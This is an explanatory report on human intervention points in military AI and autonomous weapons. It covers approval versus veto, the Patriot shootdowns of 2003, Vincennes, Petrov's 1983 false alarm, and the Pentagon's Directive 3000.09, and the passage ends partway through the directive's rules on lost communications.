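# Human intervention points in military AI: how they are specified, whether they prevent harm, and what trust they earn

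## What a human intervention point is and why armed forces want one

A human intervention point is a defined place in a system's design or operation where a named person can approve, change, pause or stop what the system does. Armed forces that use AI build these points into their rules and training, and sometimes into the machine itself. For example, an officer may have to approve a target that software has proposed, or a sailor may be able to switch off an automatic gun.

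The officer and the sailor deal with different kinds of machine. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but does not itself use force. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Two such weapons, the guns Phalanx and Goalkeeper, were developed in the 1970s to defend warships against incoming missiles, and neither needs AI to work, as the human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy*. They fire at objects that match a set speed and angle of approach. AI lets software pick out a wider range of things, including vehicles, buildings and people, which also widens the range of mistakes that a person might have to catch.

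### Where in the targeting process a person can step in

Humans control weapons within the routine that armed forces use to choose and attack targets. Ekelhof (2018) argued in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that any analysis of human control should start from that routine. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the pursuit of a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

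In the find step, a sensor picks up something that may be a target. Staff then fix it by turning more sensors on it to establish what it is and exactly where it is. They track it while the decision is pending, and if they lose it they have to identify it again. Staff of the air operations centre make the decision in the "target" step. They choose a weapon and estimate the harm to nearby civilians and property. They check the plan against the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) and the list of places it may not strike, and they obtain approval. In the engage step, they confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to whoever operates the weapon. In the assess step, sensors collect evidence of what the strike did.

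The same steps can run at very different speeds. Schraagen writes that the process may involve hundreds of people over months when a strike is planned well ahead. For a fleeting target, the Air Force expects that staff may have only minutes to finish, and it advises them to carry out steps in parallel to save time. The target step can be the longest of the six because it contains so many checks, so a commander in a hurry can save the most time by shortening the step in which people do most of the checking. Under the doctrine, targeting and engagement may go ahead without lengthy coordination and approval when the aircraft that finds the target also carries the weapon.

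A person can intervene at five places along this chain, and each has its own consequence when the person stays passive.

| Intervention point | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits before use | Fixes the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the force available | The system runs within whatever limits its designers or earlier users left |
| Approving a target | Says yes to a particular strike | No strike takes place |
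| Vetoing an attack in progress | Cancels a strike that is already under way | The strike goes ahead |
| Shutting the system down | Switches it off or takes manual control | The system keeps running |
| Reviewing afterwards | Finds out what the strike hit and why, and changes the system or the rules | The same error can recur |

Limits on what a weapon can do matter more to human control than the public debate about buttons suggests. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), found that every autonomous weapon then in service let a person restrict where and for how long it operated and what it could attack. Users can also control the surroundings, for instance by declaring a zone that civilian ships and aircraft must avoid. On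 a close-in gun, operators set upper and lower bounds for speed and angle, and the gun fires at anything within them, including friendly objects. Unless someone later catches a mistake in these settings, the gun will act on it.

Nobody can supervise a landmine, so armies relied on limits alone, such as fences and warning signs. These failed to protect civilians, and many governments banned anti-personnel mines by treaty in 1997.

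People also tend to forget review, because it comes too late to change the strike. In the Air Force's account of the six steps, assessment means comparing a strike's result with its intended effect, mainly so that commanders can decide whether to attack again. Reviewers who want to prevent the next mistake must also check whether the target was the right one.

### Approval and veto

A weapon system that needs approval holds its fire until an operator agrees, whereas one subject to veto fires unless an operator objects in time. Both involve a person in the decision to fire, and official statements often treat them alike, but they have different results when the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming. The target then escapes if the system needs approval, while a system subject to veto strikes whatever it has selected, rightly or wrongly.

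Which default is better depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Adrian Saxton, a practitioner with a background in defence technology, writes in the essay *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (2026) that a missile skimming the sea gives a ship's crew two or three seconds to respond. If the ship's gun waited for approval, the ship could be lost, and the gun's targets are missiles with nobody aboard. A strike on a house is rarely so urgent, and a wrong strike kills the people inside, so the case for requiring approval is much stronger.

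Boulanin and colleagues set out four degrees of human choice, which they adapted from earlier work by Daniele Amoroso and others:

1. The user deliberates about the target before any use of force.
2. The system offers a list of targets and the user chooses from it.
3. The system selects a target and the user must approve the attack.
4. The system selects and attacks, and the user can only cancel.

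The default changes between the third degree and the fourth, but the difference disappears in practice if the person at the third degree approves everything. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a system whose users rubber-stamp its proposals may in effect be an autonomous weapon. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the American delegation to the United Nations talks on these weapons making much the same point, that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgment, if any. Requiring approval is safer only as long as people sometimes refuse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to miss problems it does not flag, makes refusal less likely, and experimenters have measured the strength of this bias.

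If the radio link fails, an operator can also no longer veto a strike, but an approval already given still stands. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens, while each drone could adjust its path, sort targets by computer vision and detonate even after it lost the signal. A force that promises a veto therefore has to say what the weapon will do when nobody can reach it.

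### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion describes these arrangements with three labels. The "loop" is the repeated cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts.

- Human in the loop: the system does not act until a person approves the action.
- Human on the loop: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- Human out of the loop: the system acts with no person able to intervene in time.

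*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023), a primer from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, matches each degree of human involvement to a kind of task. Approval suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a route. Supervision suits actions that come too fast for a person to approve one by one. Leaving the person out may suit a craft that cannot keep regular contact with its operators. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, the political scientist Ingvild Bode (2025) is blunter about supervision, noting that the operator may have only a limited time to veto an action.

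The labels are hard to apply because using a weapon involves many decisions, and a person can stand in a different relation to each. All three labels apply to Phalanx, for example. A sailor decides to switch the gun on, so a human is in the loop for that decision. In automatic mode, the gun tracks and fires by itself under supervision, so the human is on the loop for the engagement as a whole. If a missile arrives within two or three seconds, nobody has time to object, so the human is in effect out of the loop for that missile. When someone offers the phrase "in the loop" as an assurance, Saxton asks "which loop, and where in it?", a question that cannot be answered until the speaker names the decision.

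The labels also don't distinguish what a machine can do from what its owners let it do. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission on its own, as having an operator "on the loop". But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which would put the operator "in the loop". The difference lies in settings and procedures that a customer or commander can change.

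Writers define "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. Boulanin and colleagues count the power to authorise an attack among their on-the-loop measures, although most other authors say that this power puts a human in the loop. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous even if a human on the loop can override it.

Governments have tried to move beyond the labels with broader standards, such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment". Writing for the ICRC, Ekelhof (2018) compared the descriptions behind these phrases and found them largely similar. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) doubted that one rule could work for every weapon and every use, since such a rule tends to be too loose or too strict. The two findings are compatible, because governments can agree on a general aim and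 still have to specify, for each weapon, who may stop what. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) stress in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* that higher-level decisions also shape lower ones, so an operator who approves a strike works within aims and rules that other people set at the strategic and operational levels.

### Four reasons for keeping a person there

Armed forces would want control even without outside pressure. Commanders want weapons to serve the current plan, and Boulanin and colleagues observe that military institutions have historically used technology to gain more control over force. Officials and scholars who argue for particular intervention points generally give four reasons.

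Armed forces want a human intervention point partly because people can catch a machine's errors. Such errors can cause an unintended engagement, which is a use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that autonomous systems could beat people at recognising objects under narrow conditions but still struggled with intent and context. An enemy could fool them with decoys, and they coped badly with situations that their programmers had not foreseen. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, but the problems of deception and surprise depend less on how recent the software is, because opponents look for whatever its designers missed.

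A human check helps when the person's errors differ from the machine's, because one may then spot what the other missed. This does not require people to be better judges in general, and sometimes they are worse. Boulanin and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of operators relying too little on their automated system. A machine can also act as a check on a person. Hobbs and Li describe an automatic system on the F-16 fighter that takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and is credited with saving 13 pilots.

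Armed forces also want an intervention point because of the law of war. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause harm to civilians that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to verify targets and spare civilians, including calling off an attack once it appears unlawful. These rules bind people and require judgments about particular situations.

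Lawyers disagree about when someone has to make those judgments. Roorda (2015) argued in *NATO's Targeting Process* that no rule requires the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh proportionality. On this view, a commander complies by judging beforehand in what circumstances to use the system. Boulanin and colleagues answer that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace controls at the point of use, because a person or a building can gain or lose protection quickly. The strength of Roorda's position depends largely on how much the facts can change between launch and impact. It is easy to accept for a weapon that strikes within a minute over open sea, but when a weapon searches a town for hours, compliance depends far more on what its user could foresee.

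The third reason is responsibility. Governments at the UN talks agreed in 2019 that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. A weapon cannot stand trial or explain itself to a victim's family, and in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn of a gap between legal and moral responsibility. They also describe a "moral buffer", the distance a machine puts between people and the consequences of their acts, which makes users feel less answerable. Naming a person at an intervention point formally closes the gap, even if that person had only four seconds and a blurred image to judge by. An arrangement can therefore provide someone to blame without doing anything to prevent the harm.

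The last reason is trust. Hobbs and Li define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Crews who do not trust a system turn it off. In one study of the F-16's collision system, a pilot said that pilots would probably turn it off after a single mistake. Allies who fight alongside an automated weapon also have a stake in its reliability, as does the public whose government uses it.

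Too much trust leads people to rely on a system in conditions it cannot handle, while too little leaves a useful one idle. Trust should therefore be calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand. A human check justifies more trust only if it makes the system more reliable. Saxton suspects that "human in the loop" is often used to soothe listeners without committing anyone to a specific design, and Bode writes that the person at the end of the process risks being ornamental. If so, the check raises trust without reducing the danger. How soldiers and citizens actually respond to human checks has to be measured through surveys and experiments.

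### Five conditions for an effective intervention

According to Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), most participants in the international debate agree that control should mean more than being able to abort an attack at the last moment. An intervention point reduces harm only if the person at that point meets five conditions.

1. The person sees the relevant facts. A video feed shows a target and its surroundings, whereas a radar screen shows a symbol. Bode adds that decision-support software may leave out the context that explains why people behave as they do.
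2. The person understands those facts and the system. Users need not know its inner workings, but they must be able to predict what it will do. That takes training, which has to continue because unused skills fade.
3. The person has time. The delay between a user's command and the weapon's response can run from milliseconds to minutes. A supervisor who has watched an uneventful screen for hours also needs time to grasp what is going on.
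4. The person has authority. Air Force doctrine advises commanders to delegate the power to engage to the post with the best picture of the situation and a direct line to the weapon's operators. The same logic applies to stopping, since an operator who must first ask permission spends the available seconds asking.
5. The person has a working means of stopping the system, such as a control that still functions under jamming. Designers can add a fail-safe that makes the weapon halt, return or destroy itself when it leaves its permitted area.

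An intervention fails if any one of these conditions is not met. An operator who fully understands the situation still needs enough time to act and a way to stop the system, so a rule that secures only some of the conditions may achieve very little. In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require monitoring data for controllers, methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safes for manual control. As summarised in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), these provisions cover the information an operator sees and the means of stopping the system, but the summary does not mention a minimum time for intervening.

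The conditions are also expensive in people. The roboticists Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose work Boulanin and colleagues cite, proposed a rule for how many humans a group of robots needs:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_h is the number of humans, N_v the number of vehicles and N_p the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. Four drones with one payload each would need nine people. Anduril advertises teams of drones "under the command of a single human operator". Better automation may well reduce the number needed, but a force that uses only one operator has to explain who monitors the targets while that person is supervising the drones.

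All of this assumes that the system is controllable, meaning that its operators can direct, correct and shut it down, and that its behaviour changes when they do.

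## The Patriot missile system in 2003: a human veto over automatic engagement

The American Patriot air-defence system is controllable in this sense because its crew can choose how much to leave to the computer, stop an engagement before launch and abort a missile in flight. Yet during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing the three men aboard. In a third incident, an American pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the pilot's jet. Official inquiries followed, so the public record is unusually detailed about what the crews knew when they could still have stopped the launches.

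### From radar track to launch

In a Patriot battery, two soldiers sit at radar screens in a control station mounted on a truck. Once the radar finds and tracks an object, the computer classifies it by its flight profile (how it moves) and other characteristics, then shows the crew a symbol for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other type. One of those characteristics is the object's response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The battery sends a coded radio question, and equipment on a friendly aircraft should reply with the right code. Failure to reply counts against the object, although a friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its equipment is broken.

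The operator's role depends on the mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by the engineering psychologist John Hawley. In semi-automatic mode the operator is in the loop and must approve an engagement, while in automatic mode the operator is on the loop and can only veto it. Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years at the US Army Research Laboratory and elsewhere, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement in progress.

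When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for an operator to work through every step by hand. By 2003, the Iraqi missiles that crews expected could fly at up to three times the speed of sound, or roughly 60 kilometres a minute. Crews would have a few minutes at best, and sometimes only seconds, to respond.

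In that war, Patriot units had orders to engage ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They had no general air-defence role, so aircraft were not among their assigned targets.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen displayed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

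The RAF's board of inquiry found many contributory causes, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq had. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

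The crew therefore had a minute to question the computer's classification but no grounds for doing so. The board judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the symbol was right, they were the target. American investigators concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

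The British account describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests they approved the shot rather than failing to veto it. The crew had so little information that it hardly mattered whether they had to approve a shot or could only veto it.

### The F-16

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot responded by firing an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. U.S. Central Command, the headquarters running the war, confirmed this in Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. Nobody was hurt, because the radar was some distance from the rest of the battery.

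Little is publicly known about what the Patriot screen showed. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) included an unofficial claim that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the equipment on automatic. If that is true, nobody was at the screen to use the veto. But even an attentive crew might not have prevented this incident, because their veto covered only the launch of their own missile, and a pilot who detects a radar lock cannot tell whether the crew intends to fire.

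Aircrews already feared the Patriot system. When a Patriot radar locked on to their aircraft, crews made violent evasive turns and frantic radio calls to break the lock, according to the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns in his last email home, according to UPI (2003).

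### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was launched. Hawley writes that batteries kept the computer in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This turned the human veto into something close to a requirement for human approval. The arrangement was awkward because the order that allowed the missiles to launch sounded like an order to prepare.

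On 2 April, White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when one Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, also saw a missile and concluded that it was the target. According to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

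The television reporter Robert Riggs had travelled with the second battery, Echo, earlier in the war. His account of this incident in *Blue On Blue* (2004) draws on unnamed Army sources, who told him that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position. The crew could have opened a display of the object's speed to tell whether it was a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone checked it.

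Accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. The Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the officer in charge there said "Bring your launchers to ready" and wanted only to prepare. The officer either did not know that the batteries were still in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. If Hawley is right, the extra safeguard led to a launch that nobody had decided on.

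Agreement between batteries was also weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed. In *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Ding (2024) explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. Two batteries might then report the same false missile because they shared the same fault. Hawley believes there was no missile on 2 April. The Patriot interceptor switched on its seeker near the place where a missile should have been and detected White's jet.

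An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer in charge for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command's investigators found that soldiers had broken launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but Central Command announced no punishments.

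### Why the crews believed the screen

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls in Patriot's performance. The encrypted form of IFF worked very poorly, as training exercises had already shown. Patriot and other air-defence systems did not share data well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was also largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. The task force thought this approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in the war Patriot engaged Iraqi missiles only nine times, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

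With so many friendly aircraft about, even very accurate software would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that the computer recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one flight in a thousand for a missile. It would raise 9 true alarms and 41 false ones, so the share of missile symbols that were correct would be

9 / (9 + 41) = 18%

The error rate here is only an illustration. However, the task force estimated that Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny chance of error at each sighting could lead to a shootdown. In a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, the same software would almost always be right. Crews who trusted it equally in both situations had not calibrated their trust to the likelihood of error.

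They had little help in calibrating it. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. A battery in Jordan had encountered the problem before the invasion, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Older warnings had also had little effect. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's head of operational testing, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had revealed trouble telling friend from foe.

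Hawley sees a deeper cause in the job of monitoring itself. Automation changes the operator's job from controlling a system to watching it, and people are bad at keeping watch through long periods when nothing happens. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory in 2004 as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The operator then spends much of that minute working out what is happening.

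Operators also lose skill over time. The computer does the routine work, so they get less practice, and the rare cases left to them are the hardest. Simulators are of limited help because extreme situations are difficult to reproduce. In Kuwait, Riggs saw that the trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, could not get the system to imitate the false tracks that soldiers were seeing on their screens.

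Hawley says the Army made matters worse after 1991 by giving crews less training, staffing them with less experienced soldiers, and judging them by how well they performed set drills. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Systems like Patriot had to remain under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and in his experience the Army considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

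Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, so he has some stake in this explanation. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* recounts that Hawley and his colleagues found automation bias among the crews but did not put most of the blame on them. They traced the bias to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

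### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, so the order in effect removed Patriot from the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out whether the restriction would have let one through. A similar restriction was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

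The Army also added oversight to the chain of command for engagements and taught crews to question the computer's classification. Trainees now practise with incidents like those of 2003. But Hawley found that the Army had not made training much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. The same kinds of error recurred during tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

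Other recommendations aimed to prevent the mistake before Patriot operators had to catch it. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry asked for a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a live IFF check with a controller after each take-off. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over Patriot. A working cockpit warning might have saved the Tornado without requiring the operators to doubt a missile symbol within a minute.

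### Vincennes, Gettysburg and the Soviet false alarm

Giving people the decision does not by itself solve the problem. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, like an attacking fighter. About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

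Boulanin and colleagues cite the case as an example of relying too little on automation. Official investigators blamed stress and a tendency to fit the evidence to an expected attack. Ding places more emphasis on the display, which did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work this out during a battle by comparing readings taken at different times. An engineer at the company that built Aegis had argued unsuccessfully for a climb-or-descent indicator in the 1970s.

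A change of track number may also have misled the crew. In one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Sailors who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. In that case, trusting the computer more would not have saved the airliner.

In December 2024 the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, made a similar mistake. They took returning Navy fighters for missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, and shot down one fighter and narrowly missed a second. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, investigators found faults in IFF and in the data links between units, and sailors on duty did not know that IFF had failed. The investigators also found that the captain had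 lost track of the situation and that his decision to shoot was wrong given the information he had.

The best-known case of a person rightly disbelieving a warning system is the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Just after midnight on 26 September, the Oko satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then reported more launches. The Soviet Union was already on alert, Scharre writes in *Army of None*, because its forces had shot down a civilian airliner three weeks earlier and it feared retaliation. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than a handful of missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed an attack.

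Petrov had several advantages over the Patriot crews. He had minutes to decide, and he could check the satellites against a different kind of sensor that was unlikely to share their faults. No weapon would launch by itself while he hesitated. He also had reasons to suspect his warning system, whereas the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust theirs. But he was partly lucky, since the same reasoning would have been disastrous if a small attack had been real. His one correct refusal is weak evidence of how often other officers in his position would have judged correctly.

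On the night White died, officers at another battery, Alpha, about 100 miles south of Echo, saw the second F/A-18 in his flight turn into a missile symbol on their screen. Riggs's sources say that Alpha had orders to launch, but it was farther back and had more time, so its officers examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day Echo's officers saw fifteen missile symbols at once, which were probably friendly aircraft, and lost contact with the command centre. They had authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

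These accounts come from unnamed sources, but they fit the British finding that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. The equipment was the same in all these cases, but Alpha had time to check, and Echo had learned from terrible experience that the symbol could be wrong.

### The case for automatic fire

Operators do not always have more time, and waiting for approval can also lead to deaths. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers, compared with three people killed in the two shootdowns of 2003. A software timing error caused the failure, not a wait for approval, but the attack shows how many people one missed missile can kill. In 2003 commanders also feared chemical warheads.

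The argument for a veto is strongest when many missiles arrive at once. Suppose ten arrive within the same minute and a crew needs 15 seconds to check each one, so it can check only four. A system that needs approval would not fire at the other six, while a system subject to veto would fire at all ten, with six of those shots unchecked. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that a mass attack like this requires a high degree of automation. American policy on autonomous weapons exempts some supervised defensive systems from senior review for much the same reason. Hawley also warns that operators who trust a system too little can, like those who trust it too much, cause it to fail.

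Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 partly supports him. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claimed nine interceptions out of nine. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and found that none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Nobody knows how many would have got through in semi-automatic mode. But nine engagements in 30 days were not the kind of salvo that would have justified automatic fire, and coalition aircrews bore its risks for most of the war.

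A compromise that allows automatic fire only against missiles and requires approval for everything else protects aircraft only as well as the computer can tell them from missiles. Patriot's orders in 2003 were even narrower, since it had no general role against aircraft, yet it killed three airmen because the computer had misclassified their aircraft. Before the first missile appears, when commanders have far more than a minute to think, they can reduce this risk by narrowing the classification criteria to the weapons the enemy has and by keeping friendly aircraft out of the batteries' line of fire.

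## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

In November 2012, nine years after the Patriot shootdowns, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, which set general rules for weapons that choose their own targets. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved a revised text in January 2023. The directive is an internal order that binds the armed forces and the department's civilian staff. Congress did not pass it, and the department can rewrite it.

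The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, a term that also covers harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive relies mainly on controls over design, testing and approval, so most of its intervention points come long before anyone launches a weapon.

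### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". This judgment is broader than a decision about each target. A commander who is not at the controls can exercise it by deciding what kind of vehicle a drone may attack, where, and for how long. The word "appropriate" lets the required level vary from weapon to weapon, and the directive sets no minimum.

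The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, which roughly corresponds to a human in the loop. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. If operators can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, it is "operator-supervised", which corresponds to a human on the loop.

The directive does not require a human in the loop. It describes weapons that attack without further human input and explains how officials may approve them, a procedure that would have no purpose if every strike needed an operator's consent. Even senior officers have misread this. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that department policy required a person to authorise the engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains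 Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says he is "simply wrong". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

The confusion persisted in June 2026, when a defence official assured the news site NOTUS that, under the directive, American forces had always kept a person in the loop when they used autonomous functions (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may describe American practice, but the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive.

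Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends partly on what counts as a group of targets that an operator has selected. If "any tank of this model" counted, a force could let a weapon search a whole region for such tanks and still call it semi-autonomous. Under the 2023 revision, which closed this gap, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers this the revision's most significant clarification.

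The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) found the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Horowitz has defended its flexibility, telling NOTUS that the drafters wanted rules that could adapt to new technology. A flexible standard stays relevant longer than a detailed one, but it gives outsiders almost nothing to test a weapon against, since officials can call nearly any level of judgment appropriate. Any real constraint therefore has to come from the directive's more specific provisions.

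### Limits of time and area

A weapon that searches for longer and over a wider area can mistake more objects for a target, and the situation can change more after launch. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required weapons to complete engagements within a time consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. The 2023 version adds a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". Scharre concludes that the department must now limit any autonomous weapon it fields in both time and space.

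A weapon that cannot stay within its limits must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. This creates an intervention point with a safe default, because the attack stops if the operator does not respond or the radio fails.

However, the provision only helps when the weapon reaches a limit. If a drone mistakes a bus for a missile launcher five minutes into its mission and inside its permitted area, the provision doesn't require it to stop for operator input. The directive also sets no maximum time or area. A commander could have a drone search a province for two days and still comply, provided the officials who reviewed the weapon had accepted that kind of use.

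### Operators' controls and the lost link

The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, because operators cannot correct a weapon they misunderstand. The interface must show the system's status and give clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. In 2023 the department added that the interface might, for example, indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform by itself. Such a display might have helped the Patriot officer of April 2003, who apparently did not notice that the batteries were still in automatic mode.

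The revision also requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre connects this requirement to deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, which often produces systems whose reasoning is hard to trace.

The directive sets no minimum time for operators to switch a weapon off, and a deactivation procedure is of little use without time to carry it out. The closest requirement is in the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which operators must be able to stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. Other autonomous weapons also need a deactivation procedure, but the interface rules do not require that it work after launch.

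Jamming makes this gap more serious. Under the 2012 directive, if communications degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform was not allowed to select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected. A drone that lost contact could finish its attack on a chosen tank but could not look for another.

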